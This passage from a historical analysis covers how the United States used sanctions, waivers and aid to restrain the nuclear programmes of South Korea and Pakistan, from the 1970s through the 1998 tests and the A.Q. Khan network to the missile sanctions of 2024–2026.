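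The threats and the delay probably reinforced each other. Habib and Lord had noted that American leverage would shrink if South Korea could find other nuclear suppliers, and French companies were already discussing reactor sales there. If France had offered reactors, credit and the reprocessing plant together, Seoul might have accepted the loss of $249 million. Canada's cooperation removed another alternative. But denial by suppliers cannot explain why the weapons program continued after January 1976 or why Park suspended it that December.

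Some scholars think Park was ready to give up the program in return for concessions and delayed to get larger ones. Yi's questions in December and Park's public remark about the nuclear umbrella fit that view. But Park received little for the cancellation, and a leader who wanted only concessions would have had less reason to continue weapons work in secret. He may have wanted both a better security guarantee and a chance to build a bomb if the guarantee failed.

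Political scientist Etel Solingen emphasises economics instead. South Korea and Taiwan had built their growth on access to US-led markets, and they could have lost that access by building a bomb. This helps explain why both were vulnerable to pressure while countries with closed economies, such as North Korea, were not. It explains less well why they stopped when they did, because they depended on trade about as much when they started their programs as when they ended them.

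The evidence that renewed American protection persuaded governments to stop is stronger for South Korea than for Taiwan. Choi and Lee report that many scholars link the 1976 cancellation to President Gerald Ford's assurance that he would not withdraw American troops or tactical nuclear weapons. South Korea hedged further after Carter planned to withdraw them, and the end of the effort under Chun coincided with Reagan's reversal of Carter's policy. Taiwan gave up its reactor in 1988 even though it never regained its defence treaty. Good intelligence and a change of leader appear to have mattered more there.

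This is also why Washington had to repeat the pressure. It could block a plant by threatening to withhold a loan or persuading a supplier to wait, but the two governments still had scientists and reactors, and still feared being abandoned. Lodal and Elliott had foreseen the problem in July 1975.

### The South Korean experiments reported in 2004

South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, as it prepared its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the country's atomic research institute had enriched uranium in 2000 without reporting it. They had used lasers, which can be tuned to act on uranium-235 atoms while largely not affecting uranium-238. The IAEA's director general reported in November that the experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of 10.2%. Some of it reached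 77%, not far below weapons grade.

Inspectors also confirmed that scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, after the weapons program had supposedly ended. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed for one bomb. The government said the researchers had acted without its knowledge. The amounts were militarily useless, but the experiments gave the scientists experience with both routes to bomb material.

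The IAEA's Board of Governors called the failure to report this work a matter of "serious concern", but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Such a finding would have required the Board, under the agency's statute, to report the non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board noted that the quantities were small, that there was no sign the experiments were continuing, and that South Korea had cooperated with inspectors.

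Those are good reasons for leniency but not evidence that South Korea had complied, since it was obliged to declare nuclear material in any amount. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance. The Board made that finding against Iran in September 2005 and reported the case to the Security Council the following February. It had spared an American ally the formal finding it made against an adversary, though it had grounds for treating the two cases differently, since Iran had hidden a much larger program for 18 years and had repeatedly changed its account.

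## Pakistan's waivers during the Afghan war, 1976–1990

South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in January 1976, but Pakistan kept its contract with France for two more years. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after the country lost the 1971 war with India. Because Pakistan had not joined the NPT, Washington relied on U.S. laws restricting aid, which it applied in 1979, waived after 1981 and applied again in 1990.

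### The Symington and Glenn amendments

The Symington amendment ends economic and military aid over trade in enrichment technology without full-scope safeguards, and the Glenn amendment does so over reprocessing technology and nuclear explosions. A President could waive the Symington penalty only if he certified that a cutoff would seriously harm vital American interests and that he had reliable assurances the country would not develop nuclear weapons.

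The Carter administration acted first on reprocessing. In September 1977 it stopped development aid to Pakistan, without announcing it, because of Pakistan's contract to buy a reprocessing plant from France. France offered to redesign the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that nobody could use in a weapon. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, refused. This convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they cancelled the sale in 1978. That October Washington told Pakistan that aid could resume.

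By then Pakistan was also working on uranium enrichment. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, and his agents were buying parts that also had ordinary industrial uses. American analysts had expected Pakistan to use plutonium, and in April 1978 the CIA thought that even a very crude device was "probably many years away". Burr recounts that British customs officials noticed the suspicious purchases that year.

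In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and offered to let American experts visit any site in the country, but his foreign ministry later refused to allow the visits. The administration did not want to invoke the Symington amendment, because the shah was losing power in Iran and American officials considered Pakistan critically important. In March the State Department's legal adviser found "convincing evidence" of a violation, and on April 6 the administration announced that it had suspended aid. It stopped new commitments but kept paying out money already committed, and decided to go no further than the law required.

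Two senior diplomats had proposed giving Pakistan $290 million in military and economic aid, which a colleague called an "audacious buy-off". Their superiors rejected the proposal, partly because Congress would not have funded it. Hummel thought only a security guarantee against India would remove Pakistan's reason for wanting a bomb, but Washington did not offer that guarantee.

The administration then lowered its aims. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, by June 1979 officials no longer thought they could reverse Pakistan's enrichment work, and by September they hoped only to persuade Pakistan not to test a bomb or pass the technology on. Gerard Smith, now Carter's special envoy on proliferation, warned that the United States could already be accused of acquiescing in Israel's program and that another exception "would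 drain most of the consistency" out of Carter's policy. Carter wrote that he agreed.

### What the invasion changed

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Two weeks later in Beijing, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Deng Xiaoping that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would set the issue "aside for the time being" and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan against the Soviet Union. Deng advised him not to mention the subject to the Pakistanis. China was already cooperating with Pakistan on nuclear matters, and by 1982 American analysts had evidence that it was helping Pakistan design a bomb.

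Carter offered Zia $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". American diplomats kept asking other governments to block sales to Kahuta, but CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials thought Washington was now "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

Ronald Reagan offered Pakistan much more, in a package usually put at $3.2 billion over six years, and agreed to sell it F-16 fighters. State Department analysts had warned his administration in March 1981 that "Pakistan will not give up this program". In June they judged that Pakistan could probably already build a working device but would not have enough bomb material for a test until 1983. The administration argued that conventional arms would make Pakistan feel secure enough to do without nuclear ones.

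On December 29, 1981, Congress allowed the President to waive the Symington amendment's bar on aid to Pakistan if he determined that aid was in the American "national interest", according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. He no longer needed reliable assurances about nuclear weapons. The waiver power was to expire on September 30, 1987.

The same act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-113* (1981), rewrote the penalty for a nuclear explosion. A President could continue aid after a test for at most 30 days of continuous session, and only if he certified that an immediate cutoff would damage national security. Any longer extension required a joint resolution from Congress. The act thus made a test much harder to excuse than enrichment.

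### Reagan's limits

In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia denied it. The next day he told Walters that the American information "must be right", then called it a "total fabrication" in a letter to Reagan. Walters decided that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. Walters returned in October with drawings of bomb designs and warned that aid was in "grave jeopardy". Zia gave his word of honour that Pakistan would not develop a weapon.

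At the October meeting Zia also asked for the most advanced radar warning receiver for his F-16s. John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, opposed the sale because Pakistan would probably let China examine the equipment. Other CIA officials replied that Washington would lose the leverage that gave Walters access to Zia if it refused, and the administration supplied the receivers. By that reasoning, the United States could never threaten to withhold arms, because withholding any would lose the influence the sales were meant to secure.

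In November 1982, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. On December 7, Reagan met Zia at the White House and gave him a set of limits on Pakistan's nuclear activities, according to the National Security Archive. Reagan added a limit on enrichment in 1984.

| Limit | Date | What American officials learned |
|---|---|---|
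| No nuclear test | December 1982 | They knew of a test site by 1981, but Pakistan did not test in the 1980s |
| No assembly of a bomb | December 1982 | Pakistani agents sought metal hemispheres for bombs in 1982; a source reported a finished weapon in 1985, which the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm |
| No transfer of bomb technology | December 1982 | Shultz feared transfers to "unstable Arab countries"; Khan's sales abroad became public much later |
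| No violation of international safeguards | December 1982 | The IAEA had reported in 1981 that Pakistan might have diverted plutonium from its Karachi power reactor |
| No reprocessing outside safeguards | December 1982 | Pakistani agents had tried to buy machines for chopping up used fuel |
| No enrichment above 5% | September 1984 | Pakistan exceeded 5% by June 1986 and had reached more than 90% by August 1987 |

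Zia told the American ambassador in 1984 that Pakistan would not enrich above 5%, and Washington wanted this in writing. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to say explicitly that aid would stop if Zia broke the promise. In his letter of September 12, Reagan wrote instead that higher enrichment "would have the same significance" as the activities he had already ruled out. Zia did not mention the 5% limit in his reply (Burr 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*). Four months later the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

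Even if Pakistan had kept Zia's promise, it could have stockpiled uranium enriched to 5%, which already takes about 71% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Washington also had no inspectors at Kahuta, so it had to rely on intelligence to find out whether Zia was keeping his word.

Adelman thought Washington's mild protests had taught Zia that he could "lie to us with impunity". In June 1986 he urged Reagan to make Zia choose between American aid and the enrichment program, and believed Zia might well choose the aid. CIA analysts had expected in September 1985 that if aid stopped, Zia would instead reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb. South Korea had depended on Washington for its defence, but with Pakistan the dependence was mutual, because American help for the Afghan fighters went through Pakistani territory.

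### What the presidents certified

In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to make aid to Pakistan conditional on a certification that the country neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. Reagan could not plausibly have signed that. The White House and its supporters in Congress won a weaker version, the Pressler Amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler of South Dakota. It required the President to certify in writing each year that "Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed American aid "will reduce significantly the risk that Pakistan will possess" one. The amendment had no waiver, so a President who could not sign had to stop the aid.

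The amendment did not define "possess". A President could argue that a government with every part of a bomb, stored separately, did not yet possess one, much as Yitzhak Rabin had argued in 1968 that Israel did not "introduce" a weapon by building it. In July 1986 a State Department briefing book estimated that Kahuta could produce enough material for several bombs a year, but still concluded that Pakistan did not possess one. The second part of the certification required the President to predict how aid would affect the program. A President who believed that a cutoff would speed up the program could honestly sign the certification even while the program advanced.

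Reagan certified each year from 1985 to 1988 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device, and President George H. W. Bush did so in October 1989. The declassified papers do not show that any of these statements was false on a narrow reading of "possess". But they show that some officials preferred not to hear too much, fearing that if Pakistan told them the truth about its program, Reagan would be unable to certify. Zia repeatedly promised not to "embarrass" Reagan.

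### The Pervez case

In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out 50 krytrons, fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, his only punishment was deportation. Representative Stephen Solarz of New York responded with an amendment, passed in August 1985, that ends aid to any country that illegally exports, or tries to export, American goods that would contribute significantly to making a nuclear explosive. The President may waive the cutoff on security grounds.

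In July 1987 agents arrested Arshad Pervez, who had tried to buy beryllium and a very strong steel used in centrifuges and had offered a bribe for an export licence. His customer was a front company for Khan's laboratory. Adelman wanted Reagan to apply the Solarz amendment and waive it only if Pakistan ended its illegal purchases and let the United States verify that it had stopped enriching above 5%. The State Department objected that cutting off aid would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow about Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan.

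Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost flew to Pakistan in August and told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed off the charge and said Washington would "have to accept my word".

The Symington waiver expired on September 30, which halted new aid commitments. On December 17 a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, and Reagan certified the same day that Pakistan did not possess a bomb. Five days later Congress renewed the waiver for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested. On January 15, 1988, Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it. The State Department's intelligence chief, Morton Abramowitz, had written in December that the smuggling network "could not exist" without the Pakistani government's approval, protection and funding, according to Burr.

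Representative James Leach of Iowa had predicted the waiver, saying the Solarz amendment put an administration in such a difficult position that it would almost inevitably claim a national security exception. He suggested a partial cut because an official who has to choose between ending all aid and ending none will usually end none.

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who had tracked Pakistan's purchases, accused officials of misleading Congress. By his account, he told a closed House hearing in 1987 that Pervez was working for the Pakistani government, after a more senior intelligence official had suggested otherwise. Barlow later moved to the Pentagon, where in 1989 he objected to testimony that Pakistan's F-16s could not deliver nuclear weapons. His superiors suspended his security clearances and moved to fire him. The government denied retaliating, and a federal court rejected his claim for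 compensation in 2002 after the government withheld evidence as state secrets. Abramowitz's memorandum supports Barlow's claim about Pervez, but it does not show whether anyone deliberately deceived Congress.

### October 1990

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush could not make the certification that the Pressler amendment required, and the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) describes the result as a ban on most economic and military aid. Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16s that the United States could no longer deliver, as Pressler reminded the Senate (Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan also owed Washington storage fees for undelivered equipment until Congress let the President forgive them in 1996. Another senator complained in the Congressional Record that the amendment had failed and had punished only one side of the arms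 race between Pakistan and India. Pakistan's foreign minister had made a similar complaint to American officials in 1979.

The timing suggests that American presidents overlooked the bomb for as long as they needed Pakistan. Some officials had expected the nuclear program to damage relations eventually. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, the acting director of the arms control agency, warned that without nuclear restraint by Pakistan, the United States would probably be unable to maintain a significant relationship with it after the war.

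The date Bush cut off aid does not show whether he refused to certify Pakistan because it mattered less after the Soviet withdrawal or because the evidence against it was stronger. He had certified Pakistan in October 1989, eight months after the withdrawal, and the United States was still arming the Afghan resistance when he stopped the aid a year later. By several accounts, Pakistan had also resumed making weapons-grade uranium during a crisis with India over Kashmir in 1990 and shaped the metal into bomb cores. Officials' memoranda from 1982–1987 are better evidence that the war influenced how Washington treated the program.

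The 1990 cutoff was also an imperfect test of Adelman's belief that Zia would give up enrichment to keep American aid. Pakistan lost the aid and kept its nuclear program, but by then Zia was dead and Pakistan had much more to give up than in 1986.

### War aims and the effort to prevent a test

Most historians agree that Washington put the Afghan war ahead of nonproliferation. In *Defending Frenemies*, Taliaferro argues that presidents from Kennedy to Bush chose between pressure and accommodation according to what would help contain the Soviet Union. The scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller emphasise that Washington never stopped opposing the Pakistani program and kept trying to prevent a test after it had failed to prevent the bomb. In the review collection *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Hal Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate this opposition,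 citing Brown's remark in Beijing. Julia Macdonald thinks they show that Washington went further in opposing proliferation than people often assume, but not that it was as tough on valuable partners as on other states.

The record supports Rabinowitz and Miller on American aims. Before the Soviet invasion, Carter's officials had already settled on preventing a nuclear test and transfers of technology, and Reagan kept both aims. The record also supports Brands on how much Washington was willing to risk, since neither Adelman's warnings nor the evidence from Kahuta persuaded Reagan to withhold aid.

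Whether American policy prevented a test is harder to judge. Pakistan broke the 5% limit, where Reagan had threatened no definite penalty, but it did not test a bomb, which would have brought an almost automatic penalty under American law. This suggests that the threat mattered. But Pakistan had other reasons not to test. A test might have provoked an Indian attack or a series of Indian tests, and notes on a 1985 State Department paper suggest that American experts thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its bomb without one. Pakistan also held off testing for more than seven years after it had lost most American aid, until India tested in May 1998.

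## Sanctions for the 1998 tests, the 2001 waivers and the A.Q. Khan network

India said it exploded three nuclear devices on May 11, 1998, and two more on May 13. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, Indian officials had assured an American envoy in April that no change in nuclear policy was imminent, and the tests appear to have completely surprised American intelligence. Reagan and Bush had certified for years that Pakistan did not possess a bomb, but no President could deny tests that India had announced.

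### The law of 1994

After a decade of waivers for Pakistan, Congress left the President almost no choice about imposing sanctions for a nuclear test. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994 moved the Glenn amendment's penalty for a test into section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act and specified broad sanctions. Once the President determined that a non-nuclear-weapon state had exploded a nuclear device, he had to end aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit to that country. He also had to stop American banks from lending to its government, block certain technology exports, and oppose loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

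As under the 1981 law, the President could delay the penalty for 30 days after a test but needed Congress's approval to go further. The law also had no procedure for ending the sanctions, whatever the country did afterwards. Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, notes that some have called the sanctions a "death sentence".

President Bill Clinton signed the determination against India on May 13 and the one against Pakistan on May 30, without using the delay. Nobody had applied section 102(b) before, and officials needed until June 18 to announce how they would carry it out.

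### The offer to Pakistan

Washington had about two weeks between the Indian and Pakistani tests to persuade Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to test in response. Clinton sent Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott to Islamabad. General Anthony Zinni, who went with Talbott, said that Sharif's government at first refused to receive the delegation and that Pakistan's army chief arranged the visit (Dawn, *Sharif govt refused to receive US N-delegation*).

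*Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (The Diplomat, 2024) describes declassified papers showing that Talbott promised Pakistan massive financial and military aid and an invitation to Washington. Pakistan had paid more than $600 million for the 28 F-16s it could not collect. The Los Angeles Times (1998) said relief from the Pressler amendment would be the most tangible incentive available, but Clinton could not repeal the amendment without Congress. The reported offers did not include the guarantee against India that Ambassador Hummel had considered essential in 1979.

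According to Radio Pakistan (1998), Sharif told Talbott on May 15 that his government would watch whether the sanctions on India lasted. This was a sensible way to judge what Pakistan would gain by not testing. If the sanctions were soon lifted, Pakistan would have given up its own nuclear test in return for little punishment of India.

On May 21 Clinton telephoned the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. He said he had so far kept Pakistan from testing, but feared that Indian threats over Kashmir could push the Pakistanis "beyond the point of restraint". Yeltsin promised to call the Indian prime minister and asked Clinton to press Pakistan in return, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998). Pakistan announced five tests on May 28 and a sixth on May 30. Sharif had told Talbott that domestic pressure was "mounting by the hour", and a larger aid package might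 not have changed his decision.

### Wheat and the first exceptions

The 1994 law exempted food from several of its penalties but not from the ban on government credit, which foreign buyers used to pay for American crops. On July 9 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to allow farm credits again. Clinton signed the exemption on July 14, one day before bids closed on a Pakistani order for 365,000 tons of wheat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. Congress had made its first exception to protect American farmers within seven weeks of Pakistan's tests.

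In October 1998 Congress let Clinton waive most of the economic sanctions for a year. He announced in November that he would do so, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on further testing. A law of October 1999 gave the President waiver power that had no time limit and also covered the Pressler amendment. To waive the military and export restrictions, he had to certify that doing so served national security. Any waiver under the law lapses if the country tests again, so India and Pakistan still risk the original penalties.

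Clinton's first waivers under the new law show how broad the automatic sanctions had been. For India, the waivers restored trade finance, military training and funding to protect elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers.

### The effect on the two economies

*The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) found that the sanctions had a modest effect on India and a severe one on Pakistan.

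| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency reserves, April 1998 | $26 billion, about six months of imports | $1.4 billion, about 90 days of imports |
| Reserves that autumn | Above the April level by October | $458 million in early November |
| Money most exposed to sanctions | Private investment and commercial loans | IMF credit, with $1.2 billion still to come |
| Stock market | Down 27% by the end of the year, against 4% in the rest of Asia | By mid-July, down 34% more than the rest of Asia |

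The United States held less than 18% of the votes in the IMF and the World Bank, so it needed the other large economies and some smaller ones to help it hold back loans. Fourteen countries also suspended aid, though only Japan's share was large. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in loans to India, while India lost $51.3 million in American aid.

India made up for lost investment by selling more than $4 billion in bonds to Indians abroad. Morrow and Carriere blame most of the fall in Indian shares on India's budget and tariff plans. Pakistan had lost most American aid in 1990, so Washington had little left to cut, but Pakistan depended on the IMF. When the IMF money stopped, private lending dried up and the rupee lost 28% of its open-market value by mid-July. The government cut its growth forecast from 6% to 3.1%. It had also caused some of the damage itself by freezing foreign currency accounts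 on the day of the first tests, which halted remittances from Pakistanis overseas.

The law had therefore hurt Pakistan more, although India had tested first. According to the White House record of their meeting on December 2, 1998, Sharif complained about this to Clinton, who replied that he had lifted some sanctions because he knew the law would hurt Pakistan more. Clinton also offered an immediate $350 million toward the $501 million that Pakistan still claimed for the F-16s. Before the tests, reporters had speculated that Pakistan might get such a refund as a reward for not testing.

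Washington got little of what it wanted in return. It asked India and Pakistan to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, stop making bomb material, restrain their missile programs and tighten export controls. Talbott soon stopped asking India for early entry into the NPT. Neither country signed the treaty, and the US Senate rejected it in October 1999. Both have refrained from testing since 1998, but the sanctions ended too quickly for anyone to know how much they contributed. The threat of sanctions before 1998 may have had more effect, because it could have helped delay both countries' tests for years.

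### The waivers of 2001

By August 2001 the George W. Bush administration was reviewing the remaining sanctions, mainly for India's benefit. Senator Joseph Biden, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, urged Bush to lift the sanctions on India but wanted to settle concerns about Chinese missile technology before lifting those on Pakistan. After the September 11 attacks, the United States needed Pakistani airspace, bases and intelligence for a war in Afghanistan, and on September 22 Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries.

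Pakistan was still under two other sets of sanctions. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf had overthrown Sharif, which triggered a law that cuts off most aid when a military coup removes an elected leader. Separate missile sanctions applied to the defence ministry, the space agency and the National Development Complex, which works on ballistic missiles. In October 2001 Congress gave Bush the power to waive the coup restriction, and he used it every year until Pakistan held elections in 2008.

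American aid to Pakistan grew quickly. In June 2003 Bush proposed $3 billion over five years, and a year later he named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. That status gives a country easier access to American arms but doesn't commit the United States to defend it, so Pakistan remained a partner rather than a treaty ally. In 2005 Bush agreed to sell it new F-16s. When President Donald Trump suspended security aid in January 2018, he said the United States had given Pakistan more than $33 billion in aid over 15 years, a figure that includes large reimbursements for Pakistani military operations.

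### What Khan sold

A. Q. Khan had equipped Kahuta through a network of foreign suppliers. From the late 1980s he and his associates used similar contacts to sell enrichment technology to other countries. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled much of the trade, and workshops in Malaysia, Switzerland, South Africa, Turkey and elsewhere made or supplied parts.

Iran was the first known customer. In 1987 its officials met members of the network in Dubai and bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts. In the mid-1990s Iran received components for about 500 centrifuges and drawings of a more advanced model. It also had a document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, the shape used in bomb cores, but told the IAEA it had never requested the document.

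North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Musharraf's 2006 memoir. Pakistan bought ballistic missiles from North Korea in the 1990s, and many analysts suspect that it paid partly in centrifuge technology. Pakistani officials have said that Pakistan paid cash.

Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant. Starting in 1997, the network supplied 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for about 200 more, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced design. The network delivered plans for a 1960s Chinese warhead as well, in shopping bags from an Islamabad tailor. China had helped Pakistan with bomb design in the early 1980s, which most likely explains how Khan got the plans.

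### What American intelligence knew

American and Dutch officials had known about Khan since the 1970s. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to arrest him so that it could watch him. But for years the Americans tracked him mainly as a buyer for Pakistan, and the public record does not show that they understood his early sales to Iran when they happened.

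American officials knew much more by 1998. At the December meeting with Sharif, Clinton warned that transfers to North Korea would be "devastating" to the relationship. The United States was then supplying North Korea with oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium program, and Clinton said Pakistani nuclear help to the North would destroy that effort. Sharif told the full meeting that Pakistan's export record was "impeccable". Talbott answered that Washington had already given Pakistan very specific information.

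By Clinton's account, Sharif privately admitted nuclear contacts with North Korea but said his government had made no decision or commitment. He also said that Iran's Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had offered Pakistan billions of dollars for a nuclear bomb in 1991 and that he had refused. Sharif then asked for help with Pakistan's debts, an appeal Clinton summarised as "I need to be bribed by someone". The prime minister had thus told Washington about these contacts more than five years before Khan confessed.

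Lord Butler's official British review found that by 2000 British intelligence had linked Khan to enrichment equipment bound for the Middle East, probably Libya. By July 2002 British intelligence had concluded that his network was central to the Libyan weapons program. The CIA's director, George Tenet, said in 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years.

The agencies had reason to wait, because an early arrest might have warned suppliers they had not yet found, and arrests based on weak evidence might have failed. But while they watched, the network kept making deliveries, and the bomb plans reached Libya.

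American pressure helped persuade Musharraf to remove Khan from his laboratory in March 2001. In 2003 Washington sanctioned the laboratory for missile dealings with North Korea, but the State Department told Congress that the facts about possible nuclear transfers did not warrant sanctions. With the war in Afghanistan under way, Washington did not follow through on Clinton's warning that the relationship would be ruined.

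### The *BBC China* and the confession

In early October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. It was carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya by way of Dubai. The seizure made further denial much harder for Muammar Gaddafi's government, which had already opened secret talks with London and Washington that March. On December 19 Libya renounced its program, and then handed over equipment, documents and the names of suppliers.

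In New York in September, Tenet had already shown Musharraf evidence against Khan. Once Libya was cooperating, Pakistan could not keep the matter private. On February 4, 2004, Khan confessed on television, in English, and said that his government had never authorised him. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan remained under house arrest in Islamabad, and Pakistan refused to let American officials or the IAEA question him.

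Bush accepted this arrangement. In a speech on February 11 he described the network in detail and said Musharraf had promised to share what Pakistan learned. Washington depended on Musharraf and had reason to fear a confrontation that could bring him down. He had survived two assassination attempts in December, and Khan was a national hero as the father of the bomb. A trial might also have exposed what Pakistani generals knew.

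American law gave Bush another reason to accept Khan's claim that he acted alone. Section 102(b) also penalises a country that knowingly transfers bomb designs to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The President may waive that penalty, as Highsmith explains, but under the 1999 law an official finding that Pakistan had made such a transfer would have ended the waivers Bush had granted in 2001. If Khan sold the design privately, Pakistan had not transferred it. Whether this influenced Bush is unknown.

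Khan's claim that he acted without government approval is easier to believe for Libya, where the network worked like a business, than for North Korea, which was dealing with the Pakistani state over missiles. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Musharraf denied it, and both men had strong reasons to blame someone else.

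Washington sent its questions through Pakistani intelligence and could not check the answers with Khan. Pakistan's most useful help was physical evidence. Inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which Iran said had come in on imported equipment. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. Pakistan declared the investigation closed in May 2006.

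On January 12, 2009, eight days before Bush left office, the State Department finally imposed sanctions on Khan, Tahir, 11 other people and three companies, but not on any part of the Pakistani government. Less than a month later, a court in Islamabad ended Khan's house arrest. He died in 2021 without facing trial for the sales.

### The Tinners and other suppliers

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, all Swiss engineers, had supplied the network. Urs had supervised production at the Malaysian factory that made the centrifuge parts for Libya. By 2003 the Tinners were also working for the CIA, which reportedly paid them at least $1 million.

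Swiss police found bomb designs and centrifuge plans among the family's files. Washington wanted Switzerland to hand over the files or destroy them, and in November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered their destruction. Its stated reason was that the plans could help terrorists or other states build weapons. That was a good reason to destroy the weapon designs, but a parliamentary committee found that destroying the entire file had gone too far. The government also refused to let prosecutors pursue the American agents for operating illegally in Switzerland.

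The Tinners admitted their part in the Khan network, and in 2012 a court gave them sentences that required no further time in prison. The 2009 American sanctions list had omitted all three. Washington used its influence over a friendly state to protect an intelligence operation, which made prosecution harder.

Other governments were also lenient. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial in 2004 and released him four years later. South African courts gave suspended sentences to two engineers. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, an important supplier, to five and a half years in 2008, but he had already served enough time to go free.

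### What pressure might have cost

Defenders of Bush's restraint usually argue that Pakistan was helping to capture al-Qaeda's leaders. It had caught Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the chief planner of the September 11 attacks, in March 2003, and most supplies for American forces in Afghanistan crossed its territory. This help was very valuable, and Pakistan could have withdrawn it.

The defence is a better argument against renewed sanctions than against a narrower demand. Bush could have required access to Khan in return for the major non-NATO ally status Pakistan received in June 2004, or for the F-16 sale. Musharraf would still have had reason to fight al-Qaeda, which threatened his life. The events of 1998 had also shown how much Pakistan depended on foreign lenders. But Musharraf might have judged that letting Americans question Khan, a national hero, was more dangerous to him than losing the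 F-16s.

Access to Khan would have been valuable even after his network had closed, because he could have told the Americans whether Iran had also received the warhead plans and whether there had been a fourth buyer. Pakistan also cooperated less fully than defenders of Bush's policy assume. The Afghan Taliban's leaders sheltered there, and American forces found Osama bin Laden near its main military academy in 2011. Bush could not have known in 2004 where bin Laden was, and nobody can say whether a tougher policy would have led the Americans to him sooner.

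### Missiles and renewed friendship, 2024–2026

Pakistan lost much of its protection from American pressure when American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. In December 2024 the Biden administration sanctioned the National Development Complex and three private firms over Pakistan's long-range missile program. It had already acted against Chinese and Belarusian suppliers that April and against more suppliers in September. The December sanctions froze any American assets the targets held and barred Americans from doing business with them. TRT World's *Pakistan denounces US sanctions on missile programme as 'discriminatory'* reports that Islamabad accused Washington of "double standards" for waiving licensing requirements on advanced military technology for other countries.

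Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, then said Pakistan was developing a missile that could strike beyond South Asia and called it an "emerging threat" to the United States. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that such allegations against a "major non-NATO ally" were unhelpful (TRT World, *Pakistan rejects US claims on ballistic missile programme as 'baseless'*).

Relations improved after Trump returned to office in 2025. He called Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, "my favorite field marshal", and in 2026 Pakistan hosted American talks with Iran. But according to Chellaney, in *America's double standard on nuclear Islamism*, American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment for the first time counted Pakistan among the states that pose a nuclear and missile danger to US territory, along with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

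Chellaney, an Indian strategist, argues that Washington punishes Iran and excuses Pakistan because only Pakistan has been a security partner. The handling of Khan supports this argument. Chellaney gives less weight to the fact that Iran joined the NPT and Pakistan did not, and to the fact that Pakistan already has nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Around October 1, 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Waseem Pasha Tajammal, a Pakistani arms dealer, and three of his companies for allegedly supplying weapons to Iran's defence ministry. Saudi Arabia joined the action against his Saudi subsidiary, according to The National's *Pakistani sanctioned by US for 'supplying weapons to Iran'* (2026).

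## The India civil nuclear deal, 2005 to now

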